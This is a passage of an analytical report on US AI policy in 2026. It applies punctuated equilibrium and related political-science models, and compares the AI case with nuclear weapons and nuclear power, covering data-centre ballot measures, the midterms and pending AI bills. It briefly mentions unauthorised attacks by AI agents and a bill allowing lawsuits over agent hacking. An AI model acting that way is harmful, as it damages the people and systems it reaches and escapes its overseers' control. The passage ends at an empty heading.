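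Even a popular law might satisfy only part of the demand. In AP-NORC's September survey, about eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Outside testing of advanced models would address the first concern but would not help a truck driver who expects to lose his job to a self-driving truck. A general question about "AI regulation" would combine the two concerns. To find out whether a law on catastrophic risk had met the demand for it, pollsters would need to ask about that risk separately, before and after the law passed.

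## Punctuated equilibrium and the institutions that handle AI

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI in 2026, but Congress had not passed a strong law by the end of the year. Neither the issue-attention cycle nor the thermostatic model explains in much detail how a government can resist a popular demand for years and then do a great deal at once. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered an explanation in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They called it "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology for the way species barely change for long periods and then change quickly.

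### How specialists hold an issue and lose it

Congress and the president can attend to only a few issues at a time. They leave the rest to small groups of specialists, typically the officials of one agency, the members of one or two committees and the interest groups with the most at stake. Political scientists call such a group a policy subsystem. Its members adjust policy a little each year, and few outsiders notice.

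The group keeps control as long as other people accept its policy image. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) give the example of pesticides. While the people in charge saw pesticides as a way to grow more food, they treated environmental damage as irrelevant, so evidence of it had little effect on policy.

Critics can try to spread a different image, and they can take their case to a different venue. Critics who fail to persuade an agriculture committee might do better in a court or an environment committee, neither of which is responsible for raising crop yields. Political scientists call this venue shopping. A new venue publicizes the new image, which helps the critics get a hearing elsewhere.

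Most of the time, when one side pushes for a change, the other pushes back and policy ends up near where it began, a process called negative feedback. Once a new image of an issue catches on, politicians and reporters start to follow one another instead. A hearing produces news stories, the stories interest another committee, and members who had ignored the issue want a part in it. This positive feedback can turn a small shift into a large one. The eventual change is often big because the specialists had resisted smaller ones for so long. The theory's best-known case is civilian nuclear power, whose supporters lost control of the issue in this way.

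Many disturbances fail, though. After the StarLink recall of 2000, federal policy on genetically modified crops hardly changed.

### Friction, with numbers

The 1993 account was about particular issues. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) built on it to develop a general model of how institutions respond to information. To respond, officials have to notice that there is a decision to make, gather information, reach agreement and carry out what they agreed. Agreement is especially hard in the United States because the House, the Senate and the president can each block a law. Together these difficulties make up the friction in the system.

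Suppose a new problem creates some pressure for action each year, and the government acts only when the accumulated pressure reaches a threshold of 3.

| Year | New pressure | Accumulated pressure | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Policy stays still for three years and then moves by 3.4 in the fourth. Without friction it would have moved by 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.0, which adds up to the same total. The pressure in the fourth year was only slightly higher than before, though an observer that year might look for an extraordinary cause of the jump.

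The model allows for two other outcomes. Pressure can "blow over". If the fourth year had brought −1.0, because the problem eased or people turned against action, the total would have dropped to 1.4 and policy would not have moved. The government can also respond partially while pressure is below the threshold. If it met half of each year's new pressure, policy would move by 0.4, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.5. The accumulated pressure in the fourth year would reach only 2.2, too little to cause a jump. A weak law or a voluntary agreement can therefore delay or prevent a large change.

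### Why the changes have a high peak and fat tails

Before punctuated equilibrium, the leading theory of budgeting was incrementalism, in which this year's policy is last year's plus a small adjustment. If many separate causes of similar importance determine the adjustment, their sum has a normal distribution, or bell curve. This follows from the central limit theorem, even if the individual causes have very irregular distributions.

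Jones and Baumgartner illustrated this with 10,000 random draws of five variables with oddly shaped distributions, which stood for five indicators of a problem. They combined the variables into a weighted sum and measured its kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for one with a taller peak and fatter tails. The kurtosis was 2.94 when all five indicators counted equally and 5.65 when one had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each. The second case represents officials who focus on one indicator and neglect the rest until they no longer can. Jones and Baumgartner's example is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, which policymakers treated as unimportant, despite plenty of information, until photographs appeared.

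Institutional friction has a stronger effect. To represent a system that hardly reacts to weak signals and overreacts to strong ones, Jones and Baumgartner cubed the signal:

response = β × signal³

With β at 1, a signal of 0.5 produces a response of 0.125 and a signal of 2 produces a response of 8, so a signal four times as strong produces a response 64 times as large. Cubing normally distributed signals once, to represent limited attention, raised the kurtosis from 3 to about 36. Cubing them again, to represent institutional costs, raised it to 977. The exact numbers depend on the arbitrary choice of a cube, but other curves of this type also produced high kurtosis.

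In a histogram of yearly changes, the years when pressure stays below the threshold form a peak near zero, and the rare years when it exceeds the threshold lie far out in the tails. Moderate changes are less common than in a bell curve.

American budgets follow this pattern. Jones and Baumgartner plotted yearly percentage changes in congressional budget authority by spending category from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. The typical programme grew by about 4% a year, and most changes were close to that, but very large cuts and increases were much more common than incrementalism predicts. They cite other researchers who found similar patterns in American cities, Texas school districts, Danish local governments and the national budgets of Britain and Germany.

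Each category has fewer than 60 yearly changes, so Jones and Baumgartner pooled all of them. This weakens the evidence, because pooling can produce fat tails without any friction. If changes in every programme followed a perfect bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for half the programmes and 30 for the other half, the pooled kurtosis would be about 5.7. Differences between steady programmes, such as pensions, and volatile ones, such as disaster relief, could therefore account for part of the pattern.

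Friction doesn't account for all of it either. Jones and Baumgartner also ran a simulation of a million periods in which pressure built up until it crossed a threshold. The distribution of real budget changes had a sharper peak and fatter tails than the simulated one. They attributed the difference to positive feedback and limited attention, which the simulation left out.

### Large changes will come, but when?

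Punctuated equilibrium predicts long periods of stability and occasional large changes, so it seems compatible with almost anything, including either no change in AI policy next year or a large one. Shockley's critique of the theory in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change* opens with Karl Popper's standard that the better theory is the one with more empirical content. Jones and Baumgartner replied to their critics in *From There to Here* (2012) that the most important thing about a theory is how much further research it stimulates, more than whether it is right, but meeting that standard is little help in predicting whether Congress will pass an AI law.

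They have a better defence in their 2005 article, where they argue that researchers should test policy models against whole distributions of decisions rather than single ones. An insurer can know how often severe floods occur without knowing which year the next one will come. But this defence works only with a lot of data. Budgets provide thousands of changes to study, while AI is one issue with a few years of policy and no budget figure that sums it up.

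The model does support some comparisons between institutions. Policy should respond sooner and in smaller steps where fewer people can block a decision. Jones and Baumgartner expected America's national institutions to produce long delays and large jumps, because the founders designed them to prevent overreaction. They expected federalism to work the other way, since a coalition that can veto change in Washington can't do so in every state. Towns and states should therefore have acted on AI before Congress, and they did. This supports the theory only modestly, because people also notice a data centre near their home more easily than a risk from an advanced model.

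### The competing images of AI

For most of its history as a political issue, AI was a subject for specialists, who mostly saw it as a source of growth. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 by members of Congress. He counted how many presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or competition with China. Among the public, innovation was almost four times as common as ethics. Members of Congress mentioned innovation 417 times, ethics 413 times and competition 187 times.

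Schiff then checked whether public attention predicted what members of Congress tweeted about later. It did for AI in general and for innovation, but not for ethics. Twitter users are not typical citizens, and Schiff warns that his methods can't firmly establish causes. Still, the result is consistent with specialists controlling the issue, since the public had the least influence when it talked about harm. Schiff did not include extinction as a category, and he notes that an "AI safety" frame became popular only in later years.

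Extinction became a prominent image in 2023, but few people organised around it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, and a message such as "everyone dies" can make them defensive. People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly improving AI seems unrealistic. People engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

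Trippenbach and colleagues then tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Web searches showed a similar difference. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the open letters and the Bletchley summit. In late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing.

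The ranking of messages is more convincing than the explanation for it. The test did not measure whether fear of death or misunderstanding of exponential growth made the extinction message do poorly, and a simpler possibility is that people found the claim implausible. A survey response is also weak evidence that someone will vote or donate. Some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, so they had a practical interest in finding a message that works. But they published in November 2025, before the main events of 2026, and their prediction that nearby harms would mobilise more people than extinction held up well.

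Opposition to data centres was mostly about nearby harms. In a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, researchers at the University of Massachusetts found that 65% opposed a data centre in their community, as did 52% of Republicans. When asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage, such as drained water supplies, and 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, the researchers report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Voters in Ohio objected to officials' secrecy about projects as well as to electricity bills, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

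Some of the campaigners did not object to AI itself. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that Angela Huffman, who organised against a project in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said she did not oppose artificial intelligence or development in general. It would be wrong to count her among those campaigning to prevent extinction.

In Washington, however, the unauthorised attacks by AI agents and the executives' warnings made loss of control a subject for senators and committee staff, and many of the bills in Congress concern advanced models. So the surge of 2026 had two images behind it, with data centres having the most influence on voters and local politics and loss of control the most on national politicians.

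| Image | Where it had most effect | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Congress and the AI companies | Bills, a new caucus and a voluntary accord |
| Race with China | The White House, and leaders of both parties | Looser federal rules in 2025, and a push for limits on chip exports |
| Lost jobs | Opinion surveys | Proposals for retraining and a commission |
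| Data centres | Town ballots and races for governor | Binding local limits |

The race with China is a more flexible image than the others. In 2025 the Trump administration used it to argue against regulation. In late 2026 it became an argument for tighter export controls, after allegations that a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia had helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both wanted chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. An export limit may therefore become law before any general rule on the safety of AI models.

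Messages about jobs did well in the message test, but the issue led to little policy, probably because of the venues available. A company needs no permission to replace its clerks with software, but a data centre usually needs local approval, so residents could contest the decision through the approval process.

### Towns and states

Voters favoured limits in 40 of the 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. WOWO instead counted 47 measures, with 44 results against data centres and two still undecided, while FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reported 44 approved restrictions. The counts may differ partly because of how people count related questions. Wilmington, Ohio, for example, voted on four separate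 zoning changes.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Several towns banned data centres outright, and others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. A Maine measure imposed a 180-day pause. In Kansas, voters approved a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026).

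These votes are a clear example of venue shopping. Residents who had failed to persuade local officials took the decision away from them. In Piqua, Ohio, voters also recalled three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Data Center Resistance, a group that campaigns against the centres, estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has a stake in the dispute, but if its estimate is even roughly right, the industry's spending did little to protect it once voters had the decision.

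Friction may now protect the new limits, since changing a town's charter usually takes another vote, while officials can repeal an ordinance at an ordinary meeting. The limits mainly affect future projects because state law often protects existing approvals. WVXU expected most permitted or partly built data centres in Ohio to go ahead.

The campaign is also moving to larger venues. Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a 2027 vote on a state constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. They expect that states may move faster than Congress. Some of those states could also copy the safety laws that California and New York passed in 2025, but a governor who won by attacking data centres has no particular mandate to require tests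 for loss of control.

### A new majority in Congress

Democrats won both chambers. Early reports gave them 258 or 259 seats in the House. By 4 December they had 260 and the Republicans 173, with two seats undecided, according to Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. Both undecided seats are runoffs in Louisiana. The Senate will be 56–44.

AI was not the main reason for the Democrats' victory, as the polls had already suggested. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) attributed the result to prices, the war with Iran and corruption. The University of Massachusetts researchers argue that Republicans' links to an unpopular AI industry may have contributed. This is plausible in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". But their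 survey measured opposition to data centres, not how many votes that opposition changed.

Control of the main federal venue for AI policy changed largely for reasons unrelated to AI, but such a change can matter as much as one caused by concern about AI. In January Democrats will choose the committee chairs, hold the hearings and issue the subpoenas. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, according to a legal analysis in the National Law Review. The request isn't binding, but it creates a flow of information that specialists in the executive branch don't control.

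The new majority also has limited attention. It plans to vote first on Medicaid and health insurance tax credits, and to investigate the Trump administration on many subjects.

Democrats disagree about who in Congress should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a House select panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea to protect their own authority, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports one.

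Baumgartner and Jones's theory suggests that such a dispute is likely, because existing committees gain from keeping an issue. A select committee might give more time to catastrophic risk, because it would deal only with AI. Leaving AI with the existing committees could split it into energy prices, jobs, chips and children's safety, each under a different chair. Campaigners would then have more venues to try, but there might be no committee that treats catastrophic risk as its main task.

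In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. A caucus has no power to decide anything, so it is not a venue in the theory's sense. But it could start a new subsystem in which safety is the accepted image.

The most important bill on catastrophic risk is probably the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes its main provisions. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report incidents, accept independent audits and assess safety continuously. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Other members have proposed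 or plan to propose these measures:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu | Make companies able to shut their systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order it after certain catastrophic incidents |
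| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley, Chris Murphy | Allow lawsuits over hacking by AI agents |

Anger about data centres helped some candidates who also want to restrict AI development. Crowell & Moring note that William Lawrence, a new representative from Michigan, built his campaign on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new senator, was outspoken about data centres too, and wants to ban superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped that concern about everyday harms would lead to policies on larger risks. These politicians may bring about such policies, even if most of their voters never thought about catastrophe.

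### A punctuation, or pressure against a veto?

President Trump's administration has opposed binding safety rules, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If every member votes and all Democrats agree, the new majority faces these thresholds:

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
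| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Jones and Baumgartner, citing earlier research, note that an election can replace many legislators without changing policy as long as the people whose votes decide the outcome don't change their positions. This also implies that policy can change a great deal once they do. For AI, the decision rests with a few Republican senators on the filibuster and with Trump on the veto, or with about 40 Republicans across both chambers if Congress wants to override his veto.

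Four Republican votes in the Senate look attainable. Hawley already sponsors AI bills, and Ted Cruz has spoken of common ground on catastrophic risk. Larger coalitions may also be possible. On 9 November, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill with provisions to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. But the bill also changes how the federal government issues permits, and a senator could support it for that reason alone.

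The Democrats' victory may also have made bipartisan agreement harder. Stronger pressure has encouraged Democrats to ask for more, which could lose them the Republican votes they need. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules, and would require audits when AI systems help build their successors.

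By early December 2026, attention to catastrophic risk had risen sharply in Congress, but there had been no punctuation in federal policy. The federal government had adopted no binding rule on such risk since the election, and the September accord was voluntary. Local policy on data centres had changed abruptly in the towns that voted, in some cases from permission to a ban. But those towns are a tiny share of the country's local governments, and their bans barely affect how safely companies build advanced models.

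Describing the federal situation as a build-up of pressure is reasonable but risky, because nobody can measure the pressure or knows the threshold. A supporter of the theory could say every year that pressure was building, until a law passed. The pressure could also fade if 2027 brought no serious incidents, or narrower measures could relieve it. The analysis in the National Law Review gives chip export controls and children's online safety the best chances, and warns that without a major AI incident a comprehensive law may not pass as attention turns to the 2028 presidential election.

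The Congress-elect sits until January 2029, which is a natural deadline for testing the model. A federal law that required outside audits of advanced models and let officials suspend a dangerous one would count as a punctuation, since the United States has never had either rule. If Congress instead passes a series of modest AI safety measures in those two years, incrementalism will have described federal policy better than punctuated equilibrium.

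## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power as test cases

AI has been a major political issue for less than four years, too short a time to show how attention to a possible catastrophe changes over decades. Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because American attention to them has risen and fallen at least twice since the early 1950s, and because nuclear war, like an AI catastrophe, may never happen. Nuclear power is a separate case because it had different opponents, institutions and policies, and because the models fit one issue better than the other.

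### From the fallout scare to the test ban

In the 1950s nuclear danger was hard to ignore. American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the site. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, was turning up in wheat and milk.

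*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that the number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons surged in 1954. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. By late that year, 77% wanted the temporary halt to nuclear testing to continue. The best-known campaign group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), started in 1957 with newspaper advertisements and celebrity sponsors. Boyer thinks the campaign strengthened opposition to testing, but this opposition weakened whenever relations with the Soviet Union got worse.

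In September 1963 the Senate approved a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. Attention to nuclear war then collapsed. By 1965 only 16% of Americans named war as the most urgent problem, and the issue soon vanished from the list. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. In a 1969 Gallup poll that let people name two or three problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned nuclear war.

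The arms race had not slowed down. The United States conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, and it developed missiles that could each carry up to sixteen separately aimed warheads.

This history fits Downs's cycle only in part. A magazine columnist described the mood after the treaty as "euphoria", but in Downs's sequence euphoria comes early and ends when people realize what a solution would cost. In 1963 people lost interest because the government seemed to have started solving the problem, which is closer to a thermostatic response. The treaty largely met the demand for an end to fallout, but people then also stopped pressing for disarmament, which it had not delivered.

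### Why the worry faded

In a popular explanation for the quiet that followed, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people deaden their feelings about the prospect of annihilation because it is so threatening. He called this "psychic numbing". Other writers blamed the Defense Department and its contractors, who had an interest in keeping the public calm.

Boyer found some truth in both explanations but pointed out that neither explains the timing. Nuclear war was as frightening in 1959 as in 1969, and the defence industry was powerful in both years. The same objection applies to Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that fear of death stops people from engaging with AI extinction. That fear could explain why engagement is usually low, but not why attention rose in 2023 and again in 2026.

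His own explanations involve changes in circumstances. Treaties and better relations with Moscow made war seem less likely, which was partly reasonable, since the risk depends on relations between the two governments as well as on the number of weapons. Testing moved underground, so television had little to show. Enthusiasm for nuclear power gave the atom a more hopeful image. A small group of experts took over strategy and developed the theory of deterrence, in which each side's ability to retaliate prevents the other from attacking. The theory implied that it was safe to keep the weapons in place.

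The Vietnam War also came to dominate the news and the peace movement. When SANE's board met in July 1966, nuclear disarmament was item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted to the war and related matters, and in 1969 the group dropped "Nuclear" from its name. Younger activists in Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) went into poor neighbourhoods and found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race. SDS leaders also assumed that the officials in charge were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war.

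Boyer did not try to measure how much each cause contributed, but the Vietnam War probably prolonged the decline more than it started it. The major escalation came in February 1965, after the Student Peace Union had disbanded and magazine coverage had dropped.

Governments kept signing nuclear treaties while the public paid little attention, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first agreements to limit missiles and missile defences in 1972. New policy therefore does not require public alarm. But these agreements were modest. The 1972 limits covered missile launchers and left each side free to put more warheads on each missile. One would expect small adjustments of this kind from a policy subsystem.

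### The freeze movement

Nuclear fear returned in the late 1970s. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes the revival to radioactive contamination from power plants, a renewed Cold War, and the end of the Vietnam War, which freed peace groups to work on other issues.

Organisers started work before the largest trigger. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, began drafting a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In 2026 the Irreplaceable campaign took this "nuclear freeze" as its model for AI. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes a plan for 1980 to 1984 in which activists would win over peace groups, then major interest groups, then "Middle America", before taking the issue into elections.

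Some supporters moved faster and in November 1980 put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts, where it won in 59 of 62 towns. In the same election, Ronald Reagan won the presidency after promising higher military spending. His administration's build-up, and its officials' talk of fighting and winning a nuclear war, gave the movement a much larger audience.

The movement peaked in 1982. On 12 June a crowd marched in New York for a nuclear freeze, about 750,000 people according to Hewitt and Lawson's textbook and nearly a million according to Wittner. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, puts the total at about 18 million votes, 60% of them in favour.

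Whether this wave was larger than the one before 1963 depends on the measure:

| | Test-ban campaign | Freeze campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Largest American protests | About 50,000 women in 60 cities, from 1961 | 750,000 to 1 million people in New York, 1982 |
| Support for the main demand | 77%, 1959 | 72% on average in five polls, 1983 |
| Weight against other issues | 64% named war as the most urgent problem, 1959 | Turnout of 37.6% on freeze measures, against 40.2% for all referendums, 1982 |
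| Early result | Partial test ban, 1963 | A resolution that passed the House and failed in the Senate, 1983 |

The freeze was a far larger protest movement, and support for its main demand was about as high, but it probably mattered less to the average voter. Ranney (1983) noted that the freeze measures did not produce the unusually high turnout some observers had predicted. Turnout is only a rough sign of salience, because it also depends on the other contests on the ballot, but it suggests that many people who agreed with the freeze would not have gone to the polls for it. Campaigns on catastrophic AI risk could face the same problem.

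The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan was re-elected. News coverage fell quickly after 1983. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007) dates the decline in protest from the New York rally. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE to form Peace Action, which still exists.

The main treaties came after this decline. In 1987 the two governments agreed to remove their medium-range missiles from Europe, and by the early 1990s they had stopped testing and were cutting their arsenals. Wittner gives the movement much of the credit. In April 1982, shortly after senators introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that, if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from March 1985,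 said he had drawn on the ideas of Western peace groups.

Other historians give more weight to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons, and Wittner is openly sympathetic to the movement. The evidence is strongest for the movement's effect on Reagan's language, which changed within weeks of the resolution. Its effect on the treaties is harder to establish because they also required a willing Soviet leader, and Gorbachev took office more than a year after coverage began to fall. A movement can still influence policy after public attention has faded, but that influence is harder to identify.

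Downs published his article in 1972, when public concern about nuclear weapons was low, and his model was compatible with that concern either reviving or not. He also wrote about domestic problems, so applying his model to nuclear weapons stretches it. The nuclear case gives little support to his claim that attention stays higher after a peak than it was before the public discovered the problem, since nuclear war had dropped off the list of urgent problems by the late 1960s. But peace organisations survived, and several helped to launch the nuclear freeze campaign.

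No protest on the scale of 1982 has followed, but many governments are worried, and the UN has taken up the danger again. The General Assembly recently voted for a study of the effects of nuclear war, which Mian (2026) describes as the first UN study on the subject since the 1980s. He also cites a warning about a possible new arms race from 95 states that have signed the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

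### Defence spending as a test of the thermostat

Americans wanted much more defence spending just before Reagan's build-up and much less soon after it began. The figures come from Gallup's *Military and National Defense*:

| Survey | Too little (%) | Too much (%) | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1976 | 22 | 36 | −14 |
| January 1981 | 51 | 15 | +36 |
| November 1982 | 16 | 41 | −25 |
| January 1985 | 11 | 46 | −35 |
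| January 1990 | 9 | 50 | −41 |

Net support fell by 61 points in less than two years. Wlezien's estimates make it possible to ask how much of this the thermostat could explain. With rounded numbers, his equation for defence is

change in net support = 11.5 + 0.66*D*ₜ + 0.60*D*ₜ₋₁ − 2.7*A*

*A* is the percentage change in inflation-adjusted appropriations. *D* is the change in Americans' net dislike of the Soviet Union, this year and the year before.

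If appropriations and dislike both stay the same, net support rises by 11.5 points a year, because people want spending to grow. Gallup's figure rose by 50 points in the five years to January 1981, or 10 points a year, so nearly flat budgets would have produced that rise. If appropriations then grow by 12% in a year, net support falls by about 21 points (32.4 − 11.5). Two such years would lower it by 42 points, about two-thirds of the fall Gallup recorded.

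Wlezien fitted the equation afterwards, mostly using surveys other than Gallup's, to 15 yearly changes that included these years, so this agreement is not a successful prediction. Hartley and Russett had found no such response in another study. Wlezien argued that they missed it because they averaged polls from the whole year, while people react mostly in the months just after Congress decides.

The rise before 1981 also has other explanations. *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* reports that in the late 1970s the public already saw the United States as militarily weaker than the Soviet Union, so the level of spending that people wanted was probably rising. Gallup notes that Reagan and President Carter both favoured higher spending in 1980, as did both main candidates in 2000. Between May and August of the 2000 campaign, the share saying "too little" rose from 31% to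 40%. The budget could hardly have caused such a quick change, so the candidates probably influenced opinion.

The thermostatic study covers only the years to 1991, so later data provide a fairer test. The share saying "too little" fell from 41% in February 2001 to 22% three years later, while President George W. Bush was increasing the military budget. It fell again from 37% in 2016 to 17% in 2020, after what Gallup (2022) calls significant increases under Trump. In both periods opinion moved as the model predicts.

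But the share then rose to 32% by February 2022 without a comparable cut in spending. By then Joe Biden had replaced Trump, and Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine. The "implied thermostat", in which people guess policy from the president's party, fits all three changes, because demand fell under Republicans and rose under a Democrat. The result of a related question is ambiguous in the same way. The share of Americans who think national defence is not strong enough fell from 43% in February 2025 to 31% a year later, again under a Republican president.

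The thermostatic model helps explain why the public was receptive to a freeze in 1982, when most of the demand for a build-up had gone. It cannot explain how the movement began, because two months after the Massachusetts vote half of Americans said defence spending was too low. Support for the freeze was also more than a reaction to spending. In 1983 an average of 72% supported it, but only 37% thought the country was spending too much on defence. If the polls are comparable, at least a third of Americans wanted a freeze without considering the budget too high, presumably because a freeze would also bind the Soviet Union.

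Attention and relative preference also diverged after 1983. Coverage of the freeze movement fell, but the share of people saying "too much" was spent on the military rose to 46% in 1985 and stayed near that level for two years. Similarly, a fall in coverage of AI risk would not by itself show that people had stopped wanting rules for AI.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power had an exceptionally good image in the 1960s. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, promised cheap electricity, medical wonders and power plants in park-like settings. The commission had to both promote and regulate the industry. By 1973 the United States had 37 nuclear plants in operation and many more planned.

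Baumgartner and Jones used nuclear power as the main example in their 1993 book. In *Studying Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson explain that the book followed nine issues after the Second World War through sources such as congressional hearings and the *Readers' Guide*, an index of popular magazines. For nuclear power, Baumgartner and Jones judged from article titles whether coverage was favourable or unfavourable to the industry. They counted hearings to measure congressional attention, and looked at which committees held them and whether the hearings were critical.

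All three measures changed in the same direction. By the early 1970s, unfavourable titles outnumbered favourable ones. Hearings became more frequent and more critical, and spread from a single joint committee, which had protected the industry, to many others. The image of nuclear power therefore turned negative years before the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979.

Opponents also found new venues. Williams's *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America* reports that they intervened in the licensing hearings for individual plants and put moratorium proposals on state ballots. Other groups occupied construction sites. In 1971 a federal court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to take environmental effects seriously when it licensed plants. Three years later Congress abolished the commission and transferred regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to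 promote the industry.

Cohen and Lichter gave a similar account in *Nuclear Power* (1983), though they regretted the result. They wrote that over the previous decade professionals had lost control to activists, concerned citizens and the news media, while most scientific experts still supported nuclear energy. They observed that no company had ordered a new plant since the accident.

Politics is only one reason the construction of new nuclear plants ended. Utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs were rising. The political and economic causes are hard to separate, since stricter rules and long licensing disputes also made plants more expensive. The magazine titles and hearings are good evidence that the image and the venues changed, but weaker evidence that these changes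 ended construction.

Punctuated equilibrium describes nuclear power better than the other two models do, but Baumgartner and Jones developed the theory partly from this case, so the case cannot also confirm it. Nobody in 1970 used counts of hostile headlines to predict that Congress would abolish the Atomic Energy Commission. The budget data discussed earlier are a more independent test.

The dates are still useful for anyone who expects an accident to transform AI policy. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* notes that the accident greatly increased public concern and led to stricter regulation. It recommends that people who work on AI governance try to influence the media before a comparable AI incident, because it will be harder afterwards. The history of nuclear power supports this advice. When the reactor failed, reporters already knew the critics, and committees outside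 the old joint committee were holding hearings. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks earlier. The same accident in 1965 might have had a much smaller political effect, though one case cannot prove this.

The negative image later weakened. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of fifty years of research on attitudes, found that about as many Americans supported nuclear energy as opposed it. Few had strong opinions, and most thought about the subject only when a pollster asked. Support has since been higher. In 2025 Gallup found 61% in favour of nuclear energy, and Pew reported that 59% wanted more nuclear plants, up from 43% in 2020.

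Opinion has therefore recovered much faster than construction, as one would expect from friction. A new plant still needs a licence, a site and a great deal of money. But few people feel strongly about nuclear power, so the recent majorities could also shrink quickly after another accident.

### What carries over to AI

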